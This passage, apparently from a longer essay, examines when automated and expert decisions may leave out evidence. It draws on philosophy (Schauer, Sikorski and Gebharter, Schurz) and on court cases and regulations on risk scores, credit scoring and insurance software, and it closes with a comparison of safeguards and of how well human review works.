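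Roth and colleagues offer a partial remedy for cases where two models disagree. Suppose that for 1,000 patients, model A predicts an average risk of 40% and model B an average of 20%. The hospital finds that the actual rate is 25%. Model A is off by 15 points, so its developers lower all its predictions for these patients by that amount, which reduces its mean squared error on them by 0.15² = 0.0225. The hospital then looks for another large group on which the models disagree and repeats the process. Since every round makes one of the models more accurate, the process soon ends with two models that agree about nearly everyone.

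Agreement doesn't guarantee that the models are right, as Roth and colleagues emphasise. If both models lack the same decisive fact, they may agree from the start. The models will also still differ about a few people after the procedure. Because there are so few, an institution could have experts consider each one, or use whichever prediction favours the person.

### Schauer on individual predictions

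People who object to being judged as members of a group often ask to be judged as individuals. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks this request is confused. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains his view with the example of a driver who applies to insure a bright red sports car. Cars like this have more accidents, so the insurer quotes a high price. The driver is highly skilled and protests at being grouped with other owners of such cars.

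The insurer could offer to install a black box that records how the applicant drives. A record of gentle braking would lower the price only because other drivers with similar records had fewer accidents. The insurer would still be placing the applicant in a group, though a smaller and more informative one, even if this looks like individual treatment. Any prediction from experience compares a person with others. On Schauer's account, the real complaint is that the insurer left out a relevant fact, the applicant's driving skill.

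If that is right, the complaint becomes a question of how much information a decision-maker must collect. Schauer argues that it is acceptable to stop when more information would not be worth the burden of collecting it. A black box in the applicant's car, for instance, is intrusive. And if the applicant lives near a dangerous junction, the insurer can learn of the danger only from many other customers who live there too.

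*When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises two good objections to the way institutions apply this test. First, institutions usually count only their own costs and benefits, though the person they turn down may have much more to gain from a closer look. Second, applicants are often willing to supply the missing fact at almost no cost. If an institution's system has nowhere to enter that fact, the institution can't justify leaving it out by saying it is too expensive to collect.

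### The criminalist's paradox

The reasons so far for leaving evidence out have been practical. Sikorski and Gebharter describe a case where an expert should ignore evidence even though it is free, reliable and easy to use.

A fingerprint examiner compares a blurred print from a crime scene with a suspect's, knowing that a laboratory has found the suspect's DNA in the same print. DNA analysis is more reliable than fingerprint comparison, so an examiner who takes the DNA result into account will be right more often. Sikorski and Gebharter cite a 2017 experiment suggesting that knowing the DNA result sometimes makes fingerprint experts more reliable. But the court will also hear from the DNA expert, and it needs the fingerprint result as an independent check on the DNA result.

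To see what the court loses, suppose DNA analysis is right in 99% of cases, an examiner working from the print alone is right in 90%, and their errors are independent.

| In 1,000 cases | Examiner uses the print alone | Examiner copies the DNA result |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner is right | 900 | 990 |
| The two results disagree | 108 | 0 |
| DNA errors that the examiner contradicts | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

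An examiner who copies the DNA result becomes more accurate but gives the court no new evidence. If the court doesn't know about the copying, it will count the DNA evidence twice and be overconfident. When two independent results agree, they are both wrong in about 1 case in 900, compared with 1 in 100 when one copies the other. The psychologist Jeff Kukucka points out that someone with no training could be fairly accurate by copying, but nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert.

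Forensic scientists have responded with a rule that examiners should rely only on "task-relevant" information, as the US National Commission on Forensic Science stated in 2016. Information is task-relevant if it would change the probability of the print's appearance even if we already knew whether the suspect had left it. The surface the print came from qualifies, because a rough surface blurs anyone's print. Once we know who left the print, however, the DNA result doesn't help us predict how the ridges should look, so it is not task-relevant. Some laboratories enforce the rule by hiding information from examiners until they need it. The harm to verdicts is plausible but hard to measure. No experiment has tested it on real verdicts, although a simulation published in 2022 supports the concern.

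Sikorski and Gebharter conclude that the requirement of total evidence is false as a universal rule, and offer two replacements for cases where an expert follows a well-defined procedure. One requires the procedure to use all the available evidence that it can take as input, and the other requires it to use all the available evidence that is task-relevant. Both exclude the DNA result. The judge has no such procedure to follow, so the original requirement still applies to the verdict.

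It is debatable whether this is a counterexample. If a friend asks the examiner over dinner who left the print, the best answer surely takes the DNA into account. The examiner should leave the DNA out of the report to the court, but Carnap's requirement was about estimating probabilities, not about what to put in reports. On this reading, the paradox shows that an expert's testimony and belief can properly rest on different evidence. This conclusion is smaller than Sikorski and Gebharter's, but it matters just as much for the design of institutions.

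An earlier challenge to the requirement has met more resistance. In a 2017 article on the fine-tuning argument, which draws conclusions from the fact that the universe permits life, Peter Fisher Epstein presented two counterexamples. He proposed that when we assess the outcome of a chance process, we should use only evidence we could have described beforehand. Paul Draper replied in 2020 that the counterexamples fail on a natural reading of the requirement, and Martin Barrett and Elliott Sober argued that Epstein had analysed one of them incorrectly. Sikorski and Gebharter set these cases aside as less promising than their own.

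### A component and the whole decision

The court case suggests that a component of a decision, such as one expert or one model, should be held to a different standard than the whole decision. The court has more evidence to work with because the examiner ignored some. By the same reasoning, a nodule model that ignores a collapsed lung may be a good component, as long as someone else checks the rest of the chest.

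The person who combines the results also has to know what each component used. Suppose a nodule model gives a smoker a 20% chance of cancer, or odds of 1 to 4, and the doctor knows that smoking doubles the odds. If the model's input did not include smoking, the doctor should raise the estimate to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. If the model already took smoking into account, 20% is correct, and raising it would count smoking twice. The doctor can't tell from the score whether the model used smoking.

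Sikorski and Gebharter's replacements would be too lenient as a standard for whole decisions. A developer chooses what a model can take as input, so a model given only a small crop of the scan automatically uses everything it can. The Arkansas care software also used every field on its form. When software's output is final, that output is the whole decision and has to meet the original requirement.

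### Predictive facts that a decision may exclude

People sometimes think that decisions should ignore a fact even though it predicts the outcome well. Many US states limit how far car insurers can take account of "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. A bereavement may lead to money trouble and so help to predict claims, but the customer could do nothing about it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives a related reason for avoiding characteristics that people cannot change, such as their country of birth, which is that relying on them leaves people with no way to earn a different decision. The case for excluding such facts is strongest when a rule based on things people can change would be equally accurate.

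It is harder when exclusion makes predictions worse. Schurz discusses a woodworking factory that is hiring someone for a job that takes a lot of physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so sex is relevant evidence, and the requirement of total evidence seems to recommend discrimination. Schurz's answer is to measure strength directly. If strength is what matters for the job, then

P(qualified | strength, sex) = P(qualified | strength),

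and sex becomes irrelevant once the factory knows how strong each applicant is.

This works completely only if the measurement is perfect. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants are strong enough, and the factory uses a strength test that is right 80% of the time. Among those who pass, 86% of the men and 63% of the women are strong enough, so an employer who wanted the best prediction would still prefer a man to a woman with the same result. With a test that is right 95% of the time, the figures are 97% and 89%, and the gap narrows from 23 points to about 8. This supports Schurz's view that the remedy is more information about the applicants, not less.

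Schurz considers the remaining gap the hardest objection to his proposal. He measures unfairness by counting the pairs of applicants in which the less able one is preferred, and notes that choosing at random would usually produce more such pairs than using sex. But all mistakes count equally in this measure, whoever they affect. If every factory in the region relies on the same average, the same strong woman loses each time, whereas she would sometimes be chosen if the choices were random. A society may reasonably accept more mistakes in total to avoid concentrating them on people who have already shown that the average doesn't fit them.

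Excluding a fact for this reason is compatible with Good's theorem, which holds for any set of values but assumes that using the evidence does no harm in itself. That assumption fails if counting an applicant's sex against her wrongs her. But removing the fact from a model's input may not be enough, since a model can partly recover an applicant's sex from height or work history. The care management software did not take race as an input, and it still passed over sicker Black patients.

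### Whether statistics alone can justify a decision

Another objection is that purely statistical evidence, however accurate, is the wrong kind for some decisions. The standard example comes from the legal scholar Charles Nesson. A hundred prisoners are in a yard, and 99 of them attack and kill a guard. Nothing else is known. Hank is one of the hundred, so the probability that he took part is 99%, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict him. They would be much more willing to convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right only 95% of the time.

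One explanation is that the eyewitness's evidence depends on what Hank did. If he had stood aside, the witness would probably have said so, but the 99% figure would be the same. Philosophers disagree about the details, but many accept that a bare statistic doesn't justify a belief about a particular person.

Some extend this to the allocation of loans, medical appointments and other goods. Suppose a loan should go to anyone who would repay it. A lender who rejects an applicant is treating her as someone who would not repay, so the lender needs to be justified in believing that about her. A score based only on how often similar people repaid does not justify the belief, so the lender should not decide on the score alone. Under this argument, the lender needs to add evidence of another kind but does not have to exclude any, whereas a ban on using someone's sex does exclude evidence.

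David Enoch and colleagues have a forceful reply about courts. Most parents would rather their children live under a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people than under one that convicts only on evidence philosophers approve of. Schauer's argument also makes the line between the two kinds of evidence less clear, since we know that the eyewitness is right 95% of the time only from how such witnesses have done in other cases.

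The objection is most convincing for decisions that blame someone, because blame implies that the person did something. It is weaker for a clinic that has too few eye specialists and uses scores from retinal photographs to decide which diabetic patients to refer. A patient whose score indicates a 20% chance of eye disease may have to wait a year. The clinic is not accusing the patient of anything, and if it ignored the scores, more people with the disease would miss out on a referral. The patient still has a reasonable complaint if the clinic treats the score as final and ignores a report that their sight has got worse.

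## Decisions that require attention to the individual case

A patient whose sight worsens while a low score keeps them on a waiting list may also have a legal complaint. Courts in several countries require officials to consider important facts and to listen to people whose cases don't fit a policy. US courts also require the sentencer in death penalty cases to consider whatever counts in the defendant's favour. These duties are older than machine learning, but officials who use software still have them, and newer rules impose similar duties on private insurers.

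### A uranium deposit missing from a summary

The leading Australian case on overlooked facts is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986). Peko, a mining company, had found a rich uranium deposit on land in the Northern Territory that Aboriginal groups were claiming. The commissioner who inquired into the claim had to comment on any harm that granting the land would do to others. Peko's witness was vague and suggested that the deposit lay in the middle of the company's exploration block. The commissioner recommended granting only the block's eastern corner and concluded that this limited the harm to Peko, although the deposit was in that corner.

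Peko then wrote to the minister with the true location. The file passed to a second minister and, after a change of government, to a third. The department gave the third minister a summary that did not mention the deposit or Peko's letters, and the minister approved the grant. The High Court unanimously ruled that the minister should have considered the new information.

A digest of the judgment, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, quotes the reasoning that a minister may rely on a department's summary, and that nobody can complain if it omits a trivial fact. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact has failed to take that fact into account. The presence of the information in the department's files did not excuse the minister. By the same reasoning, an agency could be at fault if it decided a case from a model's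 twelve input fields while a letter containing the decisive fact was in its own records.

The duty covers only facts that the statute requires the decision-maker to consider and that could affect the result. Justice Brennan described these as "the salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter". The decision-maker generally decides how much weight to give them, so the minister could have read Peko's letters and still granted the land.

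Considering a fact is hard to separate from weighing it when the decision-maker is a model. A minister can think about the uranium and decide that the land claim matters more, but a model that gives a fact no weight behaves exactly like one that never received it. If adding a fact leaves a single yes-or-no answer unchanged, that proves little, because the fact may have counted without being enough to change the result. If the fact never changes the answer, whatever else is in the file, somebody has in effect set its weight to zero in advance and should have to defend that choice. Justice Mason accepted that courts may sometimes intervene when a decision-maker gives no weight to an important factor.

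American courts look at the reasons an agency gave for its decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm* (1983) concerned a safety standard that let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The road safety agency concluded that too many people would detach them, and it dropped the whole standard. It never discussed requiring airbags alone, though it still accepted that airbags worked. The court found the decision arbitrary because the agency had "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".

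Lawyers defending the agency's decision offered reasons for rejecting an airbag rule, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The court refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them itself. The same caution makes sense for software, because an explanation that a person or a language model writes after seeing a score may be a good argument for the score without describing how the software produced it.

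*State Farm* does not require an agency to consider every conceivable alternative, and it does not let judges replace the agency's judgment with their own. The case concerned a general rule, so the Court did not decide how closely an agency must look at one person's circumstances.

### Policies and people with something new to say

An agency that handles thousands of applications needs rules, but applying a rule means ignoring the facts it doesn't mention. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered how firmly an agency may stick to a rule. The government could pay grants towards new industrial equipment, normally 20% of the cost, but it refused grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had bought gas cylinders for about £20 each, spending over £4 million on them in three years. If the cylinders were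 otherwise eligible, the rule cost the company more than £800,000.

The company argued that officials with discretion could not bind themselves in this way, but Lord Reid saw no objection to a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The authority need not hold an oral hearing, and it may still refuse. In this case, officials had carefully considered the company's arguments, and the company had no right to a grant.

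A cut-off score is a similar rule. Under Lord Reid's test, a public clinic could have a policy of not seeing patients who score below 0.2, but someone would have to read the letter from the patient whose sight had got worse. Automated systems often have nobody to do this. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of an error in a credit file, which an applicant could point out to a loan officer but perhaps not to an online form. In the Arkansas care assessment, even an assessor who knew about an amputation had nowhere to enter it.

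Giving the letter to a language model may not be enough either. Katz and Zamir's models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, so a model told to apply the clinic's policy might apply the cut-off despite the letter.

### Mitigating facts in death penalty cases

Sandra Lockett was 21 when Ohio prosecuted her for her part in a pawnshop robbery. According to the main prosecution witness, she waited outside in the car. Nobody had planned to kill the pawnbroker, but he grabbed the robber's gun and it went off, killing him. Ohio law required a death sentence unless the judge found one of three mitigating circumstances: the victim had helped bring about the crime, the offender had acted under duress or strong provocation, or the crime was mainly the product of psychosis or mental deficiency.

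The judge had reports that Lockett had committed no major offences, was doing well in treatment for drug use and had good prospects of rehabilitation. None of this was on the list. The judge said there was "no alternative" and sentenced her to death. The man whose finger was on the trigger had made a deal with prosecutors and could not receive the death penalty.

In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Lockett's death sentence. Four justices concluded that, in all but the rarest capital cases, the sentencer must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or offence that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. The court applied this rule in *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982). A state court had said that the defendant's family history helped to explain the killing but did not excuse it, since he had known right from wrong. Knowing right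 from wrong made him responsible, but his family history could still bear on how severely to punish him. In a later South Carolina case, the court stated the other half of the rule, that a sentencer may not refuse to consider relevant mitigating evidence.

The rule doesn't set how much weight such evidence should get, and courts can still exclude evidence that has no bearing on the defendant or the offence. It also applies only to the death penalty. In other criminal cases, judges in the United States usually tailor sentences to the individual because legislatures have chosen to allow it, and *Lockett* expressly left legislatures free to set mandatory sentences in those cases.

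Ohio had introduced its short list in response to a demand for consistency. In 1972 the Supreme Court had struck down death sentences in *Furman v. Georgia*, and several justices objected that unguided discretion made such sentences arbitrary. Ohio legislators were then considering a bill that allowed any mitigating circumstance. After the ruling, they replaced it with the list of three. The list made sentencing more consistent by excluding relevant evidence, so the low variation in language models' sentencing decisions isn't necessarily a strength.

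### Risk scores in sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. He scored high on all three scales, and the judge cited the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis argued that a score based on data about groups violated his right to an individualised sentence.

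In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. The court said that a risk score could violate the right to an individualized sentence if it determined the sentence, but that a score considered along with other factors gives the judge more complete information. This reasoning resembles the argument for total evidence. The court also barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports that include COMPAS scores must warn, among other things, that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

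The court recognised that COMPAS's target leaves out much of what a sentence is for. The tool predicts reoffending and helps to identify treatment needs, but sentences are also meant to punish and deter, and the risk of future crime has no bearing on how much punishment a past crime deserves. The court therefore called risk scores a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

The limits are hard to follow. A judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender could safely live under supervision in the community, but not to decide whether to imprison them. For many defendants these are nearly the same question. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin doubts that judges can follow the instructions, because a high score will make a lenient sentence much less likely, all else being equal.

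The state corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not account for. The Wisconsin court expected judges to use similar discretion. But the developer treats the weights as a trade secret, so a judge cannot see what the score has already taken into account. Loomis's judge said that the high scores "reinforced" other factors, including Loomis's criminal history. According to the developer's guide, COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, so the judge may have counted some of the same evidence twice.

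The judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which reassured the court. The judge may have been right, but people are not always aware of what has influenced them. A better test would be to give many judges the same file and include the score for only half of them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### When a score counts as a decision

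According to the National Law Review's summary, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, for instance if the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

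Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose the protection of Article 22 whenever one company calculated the score and another acted on it. The court therefore looked at how the bank behaved, which a researcher can measure. If staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score largely determines the decision, even if a person signs every letter.

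The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be or which facts a credit score must include, and it did not ban credit scoring. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exemption in German law applies. When a company relies on consent or a contract, Article 22 gives people the right to have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights are close to Lord Reid's duty to listen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to make it clearer that companies can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

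### Medical coverage

Some US health insurance rules are more specific about which facts a decision must use. Many people on Medicare, the federal health programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, get their coverage through private Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, federal regulations have required these plans to consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary.

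In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare explained how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but it breaks the rules if the algorithm bases the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. Suppose a model predicts that a woman recovering from a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing facility, but on day 17 her therapist writes that she still can't get out of bed safely. The plan cannot stop paying just because the predicted date has arrived.

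California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers many of the state's other health plans. If a plan uses software to review whether care is medically necessary, the software must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, and must not rely "solely on a group dataset". The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation.

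The word "solely" matters because, if Schauer is right about prediction, no useful model could avoid group data. A sensible reading is that the patient's own facts must be able to change the result. But a model can receive the therapist's note and still produce the same output as it would without it, so listing the model's inputs does not show that a plan complies.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit over this kind of software, patients and families allege that the insurer used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off nursing care. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. The judge allowed the contract claims to continue because the insurer had stated in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make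 the decisions. Those claims concern who made the decisions, so a court could decide them without determining how accurate the predictions were.

In April 2025 the Medicare agency did not adopt additional rules it had proposed for AI in Medicare Advantage, but it kept the existing requirements. It also designed a pilot called WISeR, due to start in January 2026, in which companies use AI to help review requests for certain services under traditional Medicare in six states. A clinician must review a request before a company can refuse it.

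### Four safeguards compared

Institutions can try to meet these duties in several ways. The table shows what each safeguard can and cannot catch.

| Safeguard | Neglect it can catch | Neglect it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model as one input | Goals outside the target, and facts that only the decision-maker has | Shortcuts hidden in the score, and facts that reach nobody |
| Send uncertain cases to a person | Cases where the recorded facts are inconclusive | Confident mistakes, whatever their cause |
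| Let the affected person add facts | Unmeasured information that the person has | Facts the person doesn't know or prefers to hide, and shortcuts |
| Insert decisive facts into test files | Facts in the input that fail to change the output | Facts that nobody thought to test |

Wisconsin chose the first safeguard. It works well for goals that the target omits, because a judge can consider deterrence or remorse without COMPAS. It works less well for mistakes within the score, because a judge who sees "8 out of 10" cannot tell whether the number reflects a long record of violence or a shortcut.

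Sending uncertain cases to a person is an efficient use of staff time only if the model is less confident when it might be wrong. A hospital might refer every case for which the model's probability is between 30% and 70%. Under that rule, nobody would review the forecast for the professor's broken-leg Friday, because Meehl's table still gives a probability of 90%. The two-cue model was even more confident in its mistakes when the cue it relied on most reversed, so nobody would review those either. Referral is more useful when the recorded facts are inconclusive, because a person can more easily improve on a less accurate model. An institution can also refer, for example, groups of patients for whom doctors' past decisions added information, or people about whom two models disagree.

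The affected person is often the best source of a broken-leg cue. Appeals against denials of care suggest how much that person's information can matter. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023. Plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, and some may have needed only missing paperwork, so we can't assume that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. But nearly nine in ten denials were not appealed, and some of those patients may have had equally good reasons to appeal.

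People can add only what they know and are willing to reveal. The woman in the emergency department could describe her pain but could not report a collapsed lung she didn't know about. Peko knew where its uranium was but gave the inquiry a vague answer. An applicant has little reason to volunteer facts that would count against them.

An auditor can apply the edit test to a whole decision process by taking real files, adding a fact that everyone agrees should change the outcome, and checking whether it does. For a coverage model, that fact could be the therapist's note on day 17. The auditor should also add irrelevant notes of similar length to check whether the software reacts to any extra text. If the form has no place for the fact, that is a separate fault, which retraining cannot fix.

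Such an audit needs a fair number of files. If the process ignored the note in 5% of cases, its chance of passing 59 tests in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 straight passes are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 straight passes. The result applies only to the facts tested, and a developer who knows which facts the auditor will test could train the model to respond to those and little else. The audit cannot help anyone whose case the institution has already decided.

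When a narrow instruction causes a language model to omit findings, a second model can check live cases, as in Shin's reviewer test, provided it sees the original case and not only the first model's report.

### Whether human review works

Three of these safeguards depend on a person noticing a problem and acting on it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that most of them wrongly assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong. The research it surveys suggests that people do this badly, deferring to the algorithm when they shouldn't and overriding it when it is right. Green adds that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it gives institutions a reason to adopt faulty software and shifts the blame to the employee who approved its output.

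In EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), Danielle Citron makes a similar criticism of the Loomis ruling. She warns that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a fault. If she is right, printing a warning next to the score will do little to protect defendants.

Health insurance provides an example of human review that was mostly a formality. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a system at the insurer Cigna flagged claims for denial and sent them to doctors to approve the denials. Over two months, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Nobody can read a patient's notes in 1.2 seconds, so these doctors could not have caught a decisive fact in them.

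Later evidence is more mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. But when people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to outperform both. Today's AI systems are better at many tasks than the ones in these experiments, so there may be fewer cases where people add anything by judging the same evidence again.

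A reviewer is better able to catch a model's errors when they have different evidence from the model. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who resisted many of the faulty scores, had the correct records and the power to act on them. This is evidence that Citron's warning does not always hold, at least for software faults.

The court cases show that a reviewer needs both information and authority, and the example of Cigna's doctors shows that a reviewer also needs time. The Australian minister had the power to leave the uranium deposit out of the grant but did not know it was there. Lockett's judge had the favourable reports but no power to act on them. Guidance that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 says that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the reviewer should consider all the relevant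 data.

Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. Auditors could gather some of this evidence by slipping test files with decisive facts into reviewers' ordinary work. If a reviewer approves a denial despite a note that the patient can't get out of bed, the agency can check whether the reviewer saw the note, had time to read it, and was allowed to reverse the decision.
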